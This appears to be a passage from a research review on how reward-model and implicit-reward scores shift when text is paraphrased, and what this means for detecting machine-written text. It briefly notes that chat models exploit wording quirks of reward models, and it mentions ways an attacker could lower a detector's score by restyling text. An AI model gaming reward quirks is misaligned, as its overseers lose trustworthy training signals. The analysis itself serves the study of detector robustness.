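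The analysis follows a single training step and assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed. In an ordinary reward model, raising the reward of a preferred response also raises the reward of any other response whose representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with the preferred response. In an implicit reward model, the effect depends on which tokens the responses share. Raising the reward of one wording can lower the reward of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for probability in similar contexts.

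To check this, they wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, which both learned perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the ordinary models still picked the agreeing response every time. The implicit models picked it in only about 2% of cases. This is far worse than guessing and is consistent with training having shifted the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

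This is good evidence that computing a single score from a representation of the whole text helps the score withstand rewording, but it doesn't show that rewording has no effect. When Razin and colleagues trained the models on a large set of real preferences and had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses, the ordinary reward models lost accuracy too. The researchers measured only which of two responses scored higher, not how much the scores changed.

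The result is also relevant to detectors that use the implicit reward, such as the one in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026). This reward is based on the ratio of a text's probabilities under two language models. An unlikely synonym lowers both probabilities, so part of its effect cancels, but the rest still affects the score token by token.

### A joke, a legal term and a clumsy synonym

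The first premise, that people like a text about as much after rewording, seems to hold for plain prose but fails when people like the text for its exact words.

Rewording a pun can change how much people like it. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) gives the example "I bought a boat because it was for sail". Replacing "sail" with "sailing trips" keeps the boat, the purchase and the reason but removes the joke, so readers are unlikely to like the two versions equally.

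A reward model may not detect that rewording has spoiled a text. Zangari and Marcuzzo tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on puns and on copies in which one changed word had destroyed the pun. With the best prompt for each model, F1 ranged from 75% to 83%, and the models often classified the damaged sentence as a pun because it had the usual form of one. The replacement words were not synonyms; in one case "ukulele" replaced "attention". If a reward model makes the same mistake, its score will stay the same while readers like the text less. The conclusion that the score barely moves would then be true for that text, but only because the first two premises are both false.

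Legal language is a different case because the effect of rewording depends on the reader. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes several definitions of "armed robbery" in different styles, each paired with a request it suits. A terse, formal definition goes with a request for the precise legal meaning, while a long, casual one goes with a request to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Rewording the formal definition into the casual one changes how well it suits each reader. How much people like a text depends partly on the reader and the request, so the premise has to specify them.

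Legal terms also have fewer exact synonyms than a thesaurus lists. A paraphraser that replaces "robbery" with "theft" removes the force or threat that distinguishes the two crimes. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the result is by definition not a paraphrase, since its meaning has changed, but the attacker's program will make such swaps anyway, and a detector has to score the output.

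The clumsy synonym is the most common case and the least dramatic:

*The committee rebuffed the proposition because it would have cost too much.*

A paraphraser may replace "rejected the proposal" with a phrase close enough in meaning that no reader would object strongly, but most would probably still choose the original. If 60% of people do, the difference in reward is 0.4 points. A text of twenty sentences with one such swap in each may lose more than any single swap suggests. A paraphraser that works sentence by sentence can also damage the connections between sentences, and readers may dislike the result even where each sentence is fine.

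People usually check paraphrases by grading their meaning and grammar. Those grades don't measure the size of this effect, because a paraphrase can get full marks on both and still be duller than the original. To test the premise directly, researchers can show people both versions and ask which they prefer.

The premise may well be roughly true on average for news reports and biomedical answers, since puns are rare there and readers mostly want the information. But Lee and colleagues state it for small changes, where someone rewords a few words, and test it with a program that rewords whole sentences. The premise may not hold for that attack even if it holds for small changes.

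### Other explanations for the small losses

Reward-based detectors could have lost little AUROC for reasons unrelated to what people like. For ReMoDetect, much of the reason is that it separated human and AI text widely before paraphrasing. On GPT-4's texts, the separation began at 2.88 standard deviations, so a shift of more than one standard deviation still leaves an AUROC of 87%. If Fast-DetectGPT had started at 2.88 and lost its usual 0.93, it would have ended with an AUROC of about 92%.

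ReMoDetect was also trained on rephrased text, unlike the other detectors in the test. This may have helped, as adversarial training seems to have helped RADAR, but it conflicts with the argument that a reward score survives rewording. If the score were insensitive to rewording, a human answer would keep its score after Llama-3-70B paraphrased half of its sentences. ReMoDetect is trained to raise the score in that case. A student who writes an essay and has a chat model reword half of it should therefore expect a higher, more machine-like score.

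The same training's effect on the score of a reworded machine text is harder to predict. Signs that a program has rephrased the text should raise the score, while the loss of the original chat model's style should lower it. In the T5 tests, rewording lowered the score overall, by two to four times as much as it did with the base reward model. The test that added the parts of the training one by one used only unattacked texts, so it can't show whether the half-rephrased examples made the later attack more or less harmful.

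Neither explanation applies to the base reward model, which had a narrow gap and no training for detection. Its losses may be small partly because it was a weak detector. Adding enough random noise to Fast-DetectGPT's scores would lower its separation on GPT-4's original texts from 1.86 to 1.14 standard deviations, the same as the base reward model's. Its loss from rewording would also fall, from 0.93 to 0.57, because the noise would widen the spread of scores and so shrink every distance measured in standard deviations.

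| Generator | Loss: Fast-DetectGPT | Loss: Fast-DetectGPT with noise | Loss: base reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The base reward model was steadier than the noisy version of Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4's texts but not on those of the other two generators, so the reward score seems to have had an advantage of its own in only one case out of three. One likely source of such noise is that a reward model can score some topics higher than others. After rewording, the base reward model also had a lower AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT on all three generators.

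The losses could also be small because of the T5 paraphraser's own style. Its output is machine writing too, and if the reward model favors something about that writing, the points a paraphrase gains for T5's style would offset those it loses with the original style. The small net shift would then depend on the choice of paraphraser, and one with a different style could produce a much larger shift. Shill and Nandi tested DIPPER by running human texts through it, and the same check would work here. If human texts earn higher rewards after T5 rewords them, the paraphraser is affecting the score, and the explanation can't be that people like the two versions equally.

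## Whether reward models give paraphrases the same score

Lee and colleagues' argument depends on the reward model making the same errors when a text is reworded. The best evidence on this comes from people who train chat models, rather than from work on detection. They care about this because a chat model that learns from a reward model will exploit any quirk of wording that raises the reward.

### Twenty-eight ways to alter a test

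RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher. For *reWordBench*, Wu and colleagues altered these items in 28 ways that should not affect which response scores higher, then measured how much accuracy ten leading reward models lost. Seven of the models give each response a number, while the other three are language models that read both responses and pick one.

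For the paraphrase test, Llama-3-70B reworded the prompt and both responses, with instructions to keep the meaning and style. In one example, the task was to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response, "Dolphin and shark", became "Shark and dolphin". The worse response, which lists three animals, grew from 8 words to 14 when paraphrased.

A small change to the input can reverse how a reward model ranks two responses. In one example, changing only a few words made Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, one of the best on RewardBench, score the worse response higher.

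The table gives accuracy on the original items for seven of the ten models, then the percentage points each lost under four alterations. For the typos, Wu and colleagues replaced a letter in 30% of words with one next to it on the keyboard. The decoy is a copy of the better response placed before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. A negative loss means accuracy rose.

| Reward model | Original accuracy | Paraphrase | Typos | One word deleted | Decoy |
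|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 90 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 28 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| URM, 8B | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| QRM, 8B | 75 | 10 | −6 | −1 | 3 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 88 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Skywork Gemma, 27B | 83 | 15 | 17 | 4 | 15 |
| Skywork Critic, 70B | 92 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 14 |

The largest drops in *reWordBench* have little to do with paraphrasing. When the paper added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code and "# good" to every line of incorrect code, the ten models lost between 35 and 86 points. One model lost 73 points when the prompt was put into a simple letter cipher. Nobody disguising an essay would make either change, so these results aren't evidence against the claim that reward scores withstand rewording. After paraphrasing, the seven models in the table still ranked 65% to 82% of pairs correctly, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

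Still, paraphrasing reduced the performance of six of the seven models more than typos did, and of all seven more than deleting a word did. Typos damage individual words but leave the phrasing, length and layout of a response almost unchanged. This pattern is consistent with reward models relying partly on phrasing.

### From lost accuracy to score shifts

A fall in ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far individual scores moved. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. If the better response's lead in reward follows a bell curve across pairs, the ratio of the average lead to the standard deviation of the leads fell from 1.34 to 0.67. Paraphrasing may have halved the average lead, or it may have shifted scores randomly, doubling the standard deviation while the average lead stayed the same.

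Random shifts in the scores would be errors by the reward model, but a smaller average lead for the better response could be partly correct, because paraphrasing may narrow a real difference in quality. Many of RewardBench's worse responses come from weaker language models, and Llama-3-70B may tidy them up when it rewrites both responses. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand and say they can't guarantee that the meaning stayed the same.

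The appendix to *reWordBench* charts the changes in the rewards themselves, which Wu and colleagues call large. The charts use rewards converted to numbers between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−r), where r is the original reward. This makes different models comparable but distorts the size of the changes. A fall in reward from 0 to −1 appears as a drop from 0.50 to 0.27, while an equal fall from 4 to 3 appears as a drop from 0.98 to 0.95. The charts also don't compare the changes with any measure such as the spread of rewards among human texts, so they can't be used to calculate how much paraphrasing reduces the separation between human and AI texts.

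*reWordBench* also differs from a paraphrasing attack by rewording the prompt, which can by itself change how a reward model ranks responses. *RMGAP* kept four responses fixed and reworded only the request, in three versions with the same meaning. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the best ordinary reward model tested, put the responses in the same order under all three versions in 58% of cases. This is a strict test, since there are 24 possible orders and a single swap between nearly equal responses counts as a failure. It is still easier than having a chat model write out the whole ranking, where even a model with 235 billion parameters gave the same order in only 16% of cases.

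Teachers rarely know what prompt a student used, so to score an essay with a reward model, they usually have to leave the prompt out or guess it. The *RMGAP* result suggests that the wording of the guess could affect the score.

### Training a model to ignore wording

Wu and colleagues then tried to train the problem away. They started from a Llama-3 model and used HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings. (HelpSteer2 rates each response on five scales, which they combined into one reward.) Their method has four steps:

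1. Take a prompt *x*, a response *y* and its human rating *s*.
2. Have Llama-3-70B paraphrase the response, which gives *ỹ*.
3. Let the reward model score both versions.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the following quantity, averaged over the whole collection:

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$$

The first term penalises a reward that differs from the human rating. The second is the square of the score shift, so it penalises any difference between the rewards of the response and its paraphrase. The researchers set α, the weight on the second term, to 10. If the rating is 3 and the model gives the original 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the weighted second term is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so training mainly reduces the difference between the two rewards.

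They compared this "regularised" model with a standard one trained only on the first term. The figures are in percent or percentage points, and the last two columns average over all the alterations that apply to a category.

| Category | Original accuracy: standard | Regularised | Loss from paraphrase: standard | Regularised | Loss from all alterations: standard | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
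| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 16.6 | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |

The penalty greatly reduced the loss from paraphrasing on Chat and Safety. It made almost no difference on Chat Hard, where the two responses differ in subtle ways, and the loss on Reasoning grew slightly. (The Reasoning figures are puzzling, because that category consists of maths and code, which the paper's list of alterations excludes from paraphrasing.) The training carried over surprisingly well to other alterations. Although the model was not trained on typos or decoys, its average loss fell in all four categories.

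Regularisation lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. On Chat Hard, subtracting the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing leaves the standard model at 64% and the regularised one at 60%, so the regularised model, though steadier, was less accurate even on the paraphrased items. Part of the reason may be that a model can reduce a penalty on score differences by making its scores for all texts more alike. A model that gave every text the same reward would have a penalty of zero.

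A simpler method adds the paraphrases to the training data with the same human rating as the originals. Under paraphrasing, it did better than the penalty on Safety, losing 2.4 points, and about as well on Chat Hard, losing 6.8. The penalty did better on Chat and against the full set of alterations.

There is some evidence that the regularised model also judges quality better when choosing between responses. Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose one. In the most favourable setting, the regularised model's choices won 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so some of that advantage might arise because the judge and the regularised model favour similar wording.

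Learning from human judgements was clearly not enough to make the standard reward model ignore wording. Otherwise, the second term would have been close to zero from the start, and adding it would have changed little. A developer who wants a reward score that withstands paraphrasing probably has to train the model for that.

Wu and colleagues did not test whether such training would help a detector. The gap between the rewards for machine and human text may come partly from phrasing that chat models favour. A penalty that halves the score shift between paraphrases would not help a detector if it also halved that gap relative to the spread of human scores.

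### Where the implicit reward comes from

Some detectors use an implicit reward, the log ratio of a text's probabilities under a tuned model and under the model it started from. It looks unlike a measure of what people prefer, but it follows from the way developers train chat models. The aim is a model π that earns high rewards without straying far from the starting model π_ref. For a prompt *x*, training maximises

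$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first part is the average reward of the model's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses, and β sets how much straying costs. Now define a model that multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

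where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so π* is the best possible result. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

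The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to that prompt.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each with a starting probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, training moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do, but both are too low by 0.62, which is log *Z*.

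A detector with one threshold for all prompts compares scores across prompts, where the missing term doesn't cancel. An ordinary reward model has a similar problem in principle, because its training doesn't fix the level either. In practice, the level seems to carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six open reward models to pick the top 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate responses, which leaves the order within every prompt unchanged. The average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

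Real chat models also go through several stages of training and don't reach the exact optimum, so their implicit reward is only approximate, even among responses to the same prompt.

### Why implicit rewards depend more on particular words

Razin and colleagues ran a small test with agreeing and disagreeing answers, in which implicit rewards did far worse than guessing on paraphrases. They explain how this can happen by analyzing a single training step.

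Suppose training raises the implicit reward of a preferred response that contains the token *t* at some point. The effect on another response, with the token *v* in a similar position, depends on a coefficient. If both positions have the same next-token probabilities *p*, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[v=t]-p(v)-p(t)+\sum_w p(w)^2$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. A positive coefficient raises the other response's reward and a negative one lowers it.

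Suppose "yes" has a probability of 50% and "sure" 40%, with the remaining 10% spread over many other words. The last term is then about 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If the preferred response contains "yes", another response with "yes" has a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41, and its reward rises. A response with "sure" instead has a coefficient of 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.41 = −0.49, and its reward falls. An irrelevant word with a probability near zero has a coefficient of only −0.09. The synonym loses the most because it was the most probable alternative to "yes" in that position.

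The rejected response has the opposite effect, so synonyms of its words tend to gain reward. Together, the two effects can reverse the ranking of the paraphrases. In a simplified case, where each response is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance. The ordinary model can rank them correctly if words with similar meanings have similar representations.

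The difference is much smaller with real data. The researchers trained both kinds of model on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chat responses, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on 200 other pairs, then had GPT-4.1 either translate the responses or reword them with as little word overlap as possible. The prompts stayed the same. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

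| Test responses | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |

Under paraphrasing, the ordinary models lost 6.5 points and the implicit ones 6.7, a negligible difference with 200 test pairs. But the implicit models started closer to guessing, so they lost nearly half of their advantage over it, while the ordinary models lost about a quarter. Under translation, the ordinary models lost 9 to 11 points and the implicit ones only about 3, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that ordinary reward models respond to meaning and implicit ones to words.

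Nearly all the paraphrases seem to keep the original meaning. The researchers read 40 and found one that changed it, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of the full 400. Only the responses changed here, so the ordinary models' loss can't come from a reworded prompt, whereas some of the loss in *reWordBench* could.

Implicit rewards did better on unfamiliar subjects. After the same training on chat data, they scored 73.7% on maths problems, while the ordinary models scored 51.3%, barely above chance. On code, they scored 83.0% and the ordinary models 75.4%. A detector has to handle new topics as well as new wording, so the paraphrase results alone don't show which kind of reward suits it better.

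### Length and layout

Paraphrasers often change a text's length or formatting, and reward models respond to both. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can affect a reward regardless of how helpful the response is.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured the rank correlation between reward and answer length on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test. The correlation was 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI and 0.27 for one from Skywork. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted.

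Changes in length probably have little effect on reward in a typical paraphrasing attack. If 0.37 is an ordinary correlation and length itself causes the higher rewards, a response that is one standard deviation longer would gain 0.37 standard deviations of reward. If the standard deviation of length is half the average length, a paraphrase that makes an average text 10% shorter would lose only about 0.07 standard deviations of reward. A program that condenses a text by half would have a much larger effect, but it would also drop content.

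*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test of two methods meant to remove the length effect. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Layout can have a stronger effect. In the maths items of RewardBench, the final answer always appears in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the incorrect one. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Rewards for the correct solutions fell and those for the incorrect ones rose. The models had presumably learned to associate the box with correct answers.

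A small share of the training data can teach a reward model to favor one format over another. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a model on data in which 0.7% of the pairs labelled a response in bold as better than the same response in plain type, and 1.4% did the same for lists. The resulting model scored the bold version higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. With a training method designed to remove the bias, both figures came close to 50%.

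A paraphrasing program that returns plain text in one block would remove the bold type, lists and paragraph breaks from a chatbot's answer. The reward could then fall even if every word stayed the same. A tester who compares a formatted original with an unformatted paraphrase would mistake this drop for an effect of rewording.

Paraphrase tests can also make a reward model look more stable than it is. *DARC* (2026), which uses near-equivalent rewrites to measure how unstable a reward is, warns that rewrites which keep the style may also keep the feature that the reward model scores too highly. It therefore makes half of the rewrites deliberately remove such features, for instance by cutting flattery, wordiness and rigid formatting. A paraphraser that keeps a chatbot's bullet points and cheerful opening may barely change the score, while a different paraphraser could change it a lot.

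### Dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), a study of bias, is the closest thing to a published measurement of score shifts. The researchers tested 17 reward models on texts in two varieties of English, which they call White Mainstream English and African American Language. They converted the prompts and responses of 1,843 RewardBench items into African American Language with rules that change grammar and spelling, for example turning "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Accuracy fell for every model, by 4 points on average.

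They also compared the raw rewards of each response in its two versions. All 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher reward on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. If these are average differences divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as is usual for paired data, a bell curve implies that between 67% and 85% of responses lost reward in the conversion. The shifts therefore went mostly in one direction, which is worse for a detector than random movement of the same size because it lowers the average score. (The unit is the spread of the shifts, so these figures don't convert into a loss of separation either.)

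The conversion is not a typical paraphrase. In earlier tests of the rules on social media posts, raters gave the converted posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and a reward model could reasonably give unnatural text a lower score. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Six models gave significantly higher rewards to the mainstream versions, and nine to the African American Language versions. The tweets had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so it's unclear whether the natural writing or the unfamiliar material explains these results.

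Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models gave a higher reward to a response in mainstream English than to one that matched the prompt's dialect.

An attacker who wants a text to pass as human could therefore try to lower its reward by asking for a less standard style. Readers would hardly notice such a style in a product review, but it would stand out in a lab report.

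## Reward-based detectors tested on other paraphrased texts

The last premise in the argument for reward scores is that rewording changes a text's score by less than the gap between machine and human scores. Lee and colleagues' T5 tests are one check on this premise. Runheng Liu and colleagues test it more broadly in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, which introduces IRM, a detector that uses the implicit reward. They compared IRM with ReMoDetect, ReMoDetect's base reward model and several zero-shot detectors on the DetectRL benchmark.

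### The DetectRL texts

For *DetectRL*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) collected 2,800 human-written texts in each of four categories: abstracts of scientific papers, BBC news articles, short stories and Yelp reviews. Four chat models from 2023 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama-2-70B) then wrote a counterpart to each text. The prompt included the paper's title, a summary of the news, the idea for the story or the first sentence of the review, along with the number of sentences to write.

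The team reworded both the machine texts and the human texts in three ways:

- DIPPER paraphrased them.
- A chat model polished them, with instructions to improve the "spelling, grammar, clarity, concision and overall readability".
- Google Translate turned them into Chinese and back into English.

Shill and Nandi note that each record in the source files holds a human text, a machine text and the altered versions of both, so researchers can match every paraphrase with its original. Liu and colleagues used prepared test sets of about 2,000 texts each, with AUROC and F1 as their main measures. Both measure accuracy, so readers have to infer how far the scores moved.

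These three kinds of rewording affect quality very differently. One of PaLM 2's abstracts describes "the resolvent algebra" as a new mathematical structure that provides a powerful framework. The polished version has "a novel mathematical structure offering a robust framework", which some readers might prefer. Back-translation changed the name to "Analysis algebra" and replaced a phrase about the inverse of the energy operator with "the countdowner counts". Wu and colleagues used an automatic similarity score to keep the meaning consistent, but their published examples still include this text. Nobody would like it as much as the original, so a reward model should give it a lower score.

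Back-translation also weakens detection by word-probability scores more than the other attacks do. In Wu and colleagues' tests, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 89.3% on the original machine texts, 91.3% after DIPPER, 78.6% after polishing and 22.0% after back-translation. A single figure for "paraphrased" DetectRL text averages these very different results.

The machine texts also contain phrases left over from the chat. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) found that 94.7% of Claude's texts in the collection begin with "Here is" or a similar phrase. PaLM 2 refused the task in about 1,700 cases, and the refusals stayed in the data. Such phrases make the machine texts easier to detect than texts a student would hand in.

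### How IRM scores a text

IRM scores a text by taking its total log probability under the tuned model and subtracting its total log probability under the base model. This is the implicit reward without its constant multiplier. A text with a total log probability of −180 under the tuned model and −200 under the base model scores 20. The best-performing pair of models was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, which are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

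Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty, so the part of the implicit-reward formula that varies with the prompt is the same for every text. This removes one objection to using a single threshold.

But the score is a sum over tokens, so it depends on length. A text twice as long, with the same average difference per token, scores 40 instead of 20. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best threshold changed roughly in proportion to length, and they switched to an average per token for two other collections in which lengths varied more. A paraphraser could lower a text's summed score by condensing it, even if the style stayed the same. This probably mattered little on DetectRL, where rewording hardly changed the length of the texts.

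### Machine texts before and after rewording

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing unattacked and paraphrased machine texts from unaltered human texts. The separations come from the equal-variance bell-curve model.

| Detector | AUROC: original | Reworded | Separation: original | Reworded | Share of separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 81.88 | 62.23 | 1.29 | 0.44 | 66% |
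| ReMoDetect | 97.12 | 88.59 | 2.69 | 1.70 | 37% |
| IRM, Llama-3.2-1B | 98.94 | 98.00 | 3.26 | 2.90 | 11% |
| IRM, Gemma-2-2B | 89.13 | 85.50 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 14% |
| Log-likelihood, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 97.02 | 76.08 | 2.66 | 1.00 | 62% |
| Binoculars, Llama-3.2-1B | 99.15 | 90.56 | 3.38 | 1.86 | 45% |

On these texts, the base reward model was no steadier than log-likelihood, the simplest word-probability score. It lost 0.85 standard deviations of separation, much more than the 0.3 to 0.5 it lost in the T5 tests. That was two thirds of its starting separation of 1.29, and log-likelihood lost about the same share. Log-likelihood lost more in absolute terms (1.66), but it also started with a larger separation. With enough random noise added to lower that starting separation to 1.29, it would have lost about 0.80.

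This weakens the best evidence for the original claim, although mangled back-translations may account for much of the drop. Liu and colleagues don't report the base reward model's results for each kind of rewording, so readers can't check how the model did on DIPPER's paraphrases alone.

The base reward model seems to have trouble with rephrasing in particular. DetectRL also includes machine texts with misspellings and swapped words, and on these the model's AUROC was 71.0%, compared with 62.2% on paraphrases. Log-likelihood did better on the paraphrases (76.1%) than on the texts with misspellings and swapped words (67.5%). The reward models in *reWordBench* also mostly lost more accuracy to paraphrasing than to typos.

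ReMoDetect kept a larger share of its separation than Binoculars did, but its separation started lower and ended slightly lower. Based on ReMoDetect's AUROCs, the bell-curve model predicts that its hit rate at 1% false positives fell from about 64% to about 27%. IRM with the Llama pair is the only detector in the table whose separation stayed above 2.33, the level at which the bell-curve model predicts a 50% hit rate. Its predicted hit rate fell from 82% to 72%.

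IRM must also have detected back-translated text well. If the paraphrased set contains equal numbers of the three kinds of paraphrase, the AUROC on the whole set is the average of the AUROCs on each kind. For IRM's average to reach 98%, its AUROC on each kind must have been at least 94%, even if it was 100% on the other two. By the same arithmetic, ReMoDetect's AUROC could have been as low as 66% on one kind.

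The base reward model technically satisfies the fourth premise, since the original gap of 1.29 was larger than the loss of 0.85, but the remaining gap is hardly useful for detection. IRM satisfies the premise comfortably.

Liu and colleagues have their own detector to promote, so a comparison by another team would be valuable. Most recent robustness tests leave out reward-based detectors. *DetectRL-X*, the multilingual successor to DetectRL, tested twelve detectors and Shill and Nandi tested nine, but neither included ReMoDetect or any other reward-based detector. A new comparison should be easier to run now because the *DetectZoo* toolkit includes working versions of ReMoDetect and IRM.

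### Newer reward models are poor detectors

Reward models that predict human preferences well were weak detectors in Liu and colleagues' tests. Two GRM models, which do well on RewardBench, had AUROCs of 57.9% and 54.8% on unattacked texts, barely above guessing. Three models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a later series that leads RewardBench, did only a little better, averaging between 60% and 68% across unattacked texts and four kinds of attack. These results count against the idea that machine texts score higher because people like them better, since more accurate preference models should then be better detectors.

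How these models score human text relative to machine text depends heavily on the kind of writing. The larger GRM model had an AUROC of 66% on stories but 27% on Yelp reviews, where it usually gave the human text the higher reward. (These figures mix attacked and unattacked texts.) ReMoDetect's base reward model also varied, from 95% on stories to 58% on scientific abstracts, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that it did better on stories than on news and biomedical answers.

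The older base reward model may detect machine text better because of the surface pattern that its developers suspect is in its synthetic training set. If that pattern is typical of chat models, the reward model would have learned to detect their text by accident. Newer reward models learn largely from comparisons between two chat-model responses, and a style they share can't affect which one is preferred. This explanation is a guess, since Liu and colleagues didn't vary the training data.

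Either way, a stable score would not rescue these models, since they barely separate the original texts.

### Why the implicit reward may have held up

IRM's success is surprising because implicit rewards did far worse than guessing on paraphrases in the small test by Razin and colleagues. The difference has several possible explanations, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them.

One is that a rare synonym is improbable under both of IRM's models, so most of its effect cancels. In the earlier example, a paraphraser replaced ten tokens of a 100-token machine text with synonyms, lowering the log probability at each of those positions from −1.5 to −6.0. Suppose those values came from the tuned model, and the base model gave every original token a log probability 0.2 lower. The original text then has an implicit reward of 100 × 0.2 = 20. If both models give each synonym the same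 probability, those ten positions contribute nothing after the swap, and the reward falls to 18. If human texts average 0, the paraphrase removes a tenth of the gap between machine and human text, whereas the same swap removed three quarters of the gap in log-likelihood.

Binoculars also uses two models but doesn't benefit from this cancellation. Its numerator includes the synonym's full improbability under one model. The other model contributes only its predictions of what might come next, which don't depend on whether the paraphraser picked a common or rare word for that position.

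The tasks are also different. Razin and colleagues measured which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer, which can depend on a single word. IRM adds up small differences over hundreds of tokens to decide whether a text resembles the output of a chat model. Its score can be sensitive to every word and still be right, as long as the replacement words are also more typical of the tuned model than of the base model.

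Results on other generators support the idea that IRM mainly detects the effects of chat training. On texts from the RAID collection, IRM's AUROC was 99.4% for the chat version of Mistral and 62.3% for the base version. ReMoDetect's figures were 97.7% and 59.2%. Both detectors also had AUROCs of at least 95% on texts by some later models (DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini).

Leftover chat phrases could also have helped, because a tuned model is much more likely than a base model to begin with "Here is". But they can't be the main explanation, because Dingfelder and Riess's search found such patterns in only about 2% of GPT-3.5's texts, and IRM's AUROC on GPT-3.5 was 97.4%, slightly higher than on Claude.

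### The choice of model pair

IRM's AUROC fell by 3.6 points under paraphrasing with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.9 with Llama-3.2-1B. The separation fell less with the Gemma pair, by 0.25 standard deviations compared with 0.36, but the Gemma pair had separated the original texts less well. IRM still withstood paraphrasing much better than the other detectors that Liu and colleagues ran on the Gemma pair. Binoculars, for example, started well ahead of IRM but finished behind it, falling from 97.2% to 79.4%.

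The Gemma pair had trouble with informal writing. Its AUROC was about 97% on scientific abstracts and news, 76% on stories and 68% on reviews, while the Llama pair reached at least 97% on all four. (These test sets again mix attacked and unattacked texts.)

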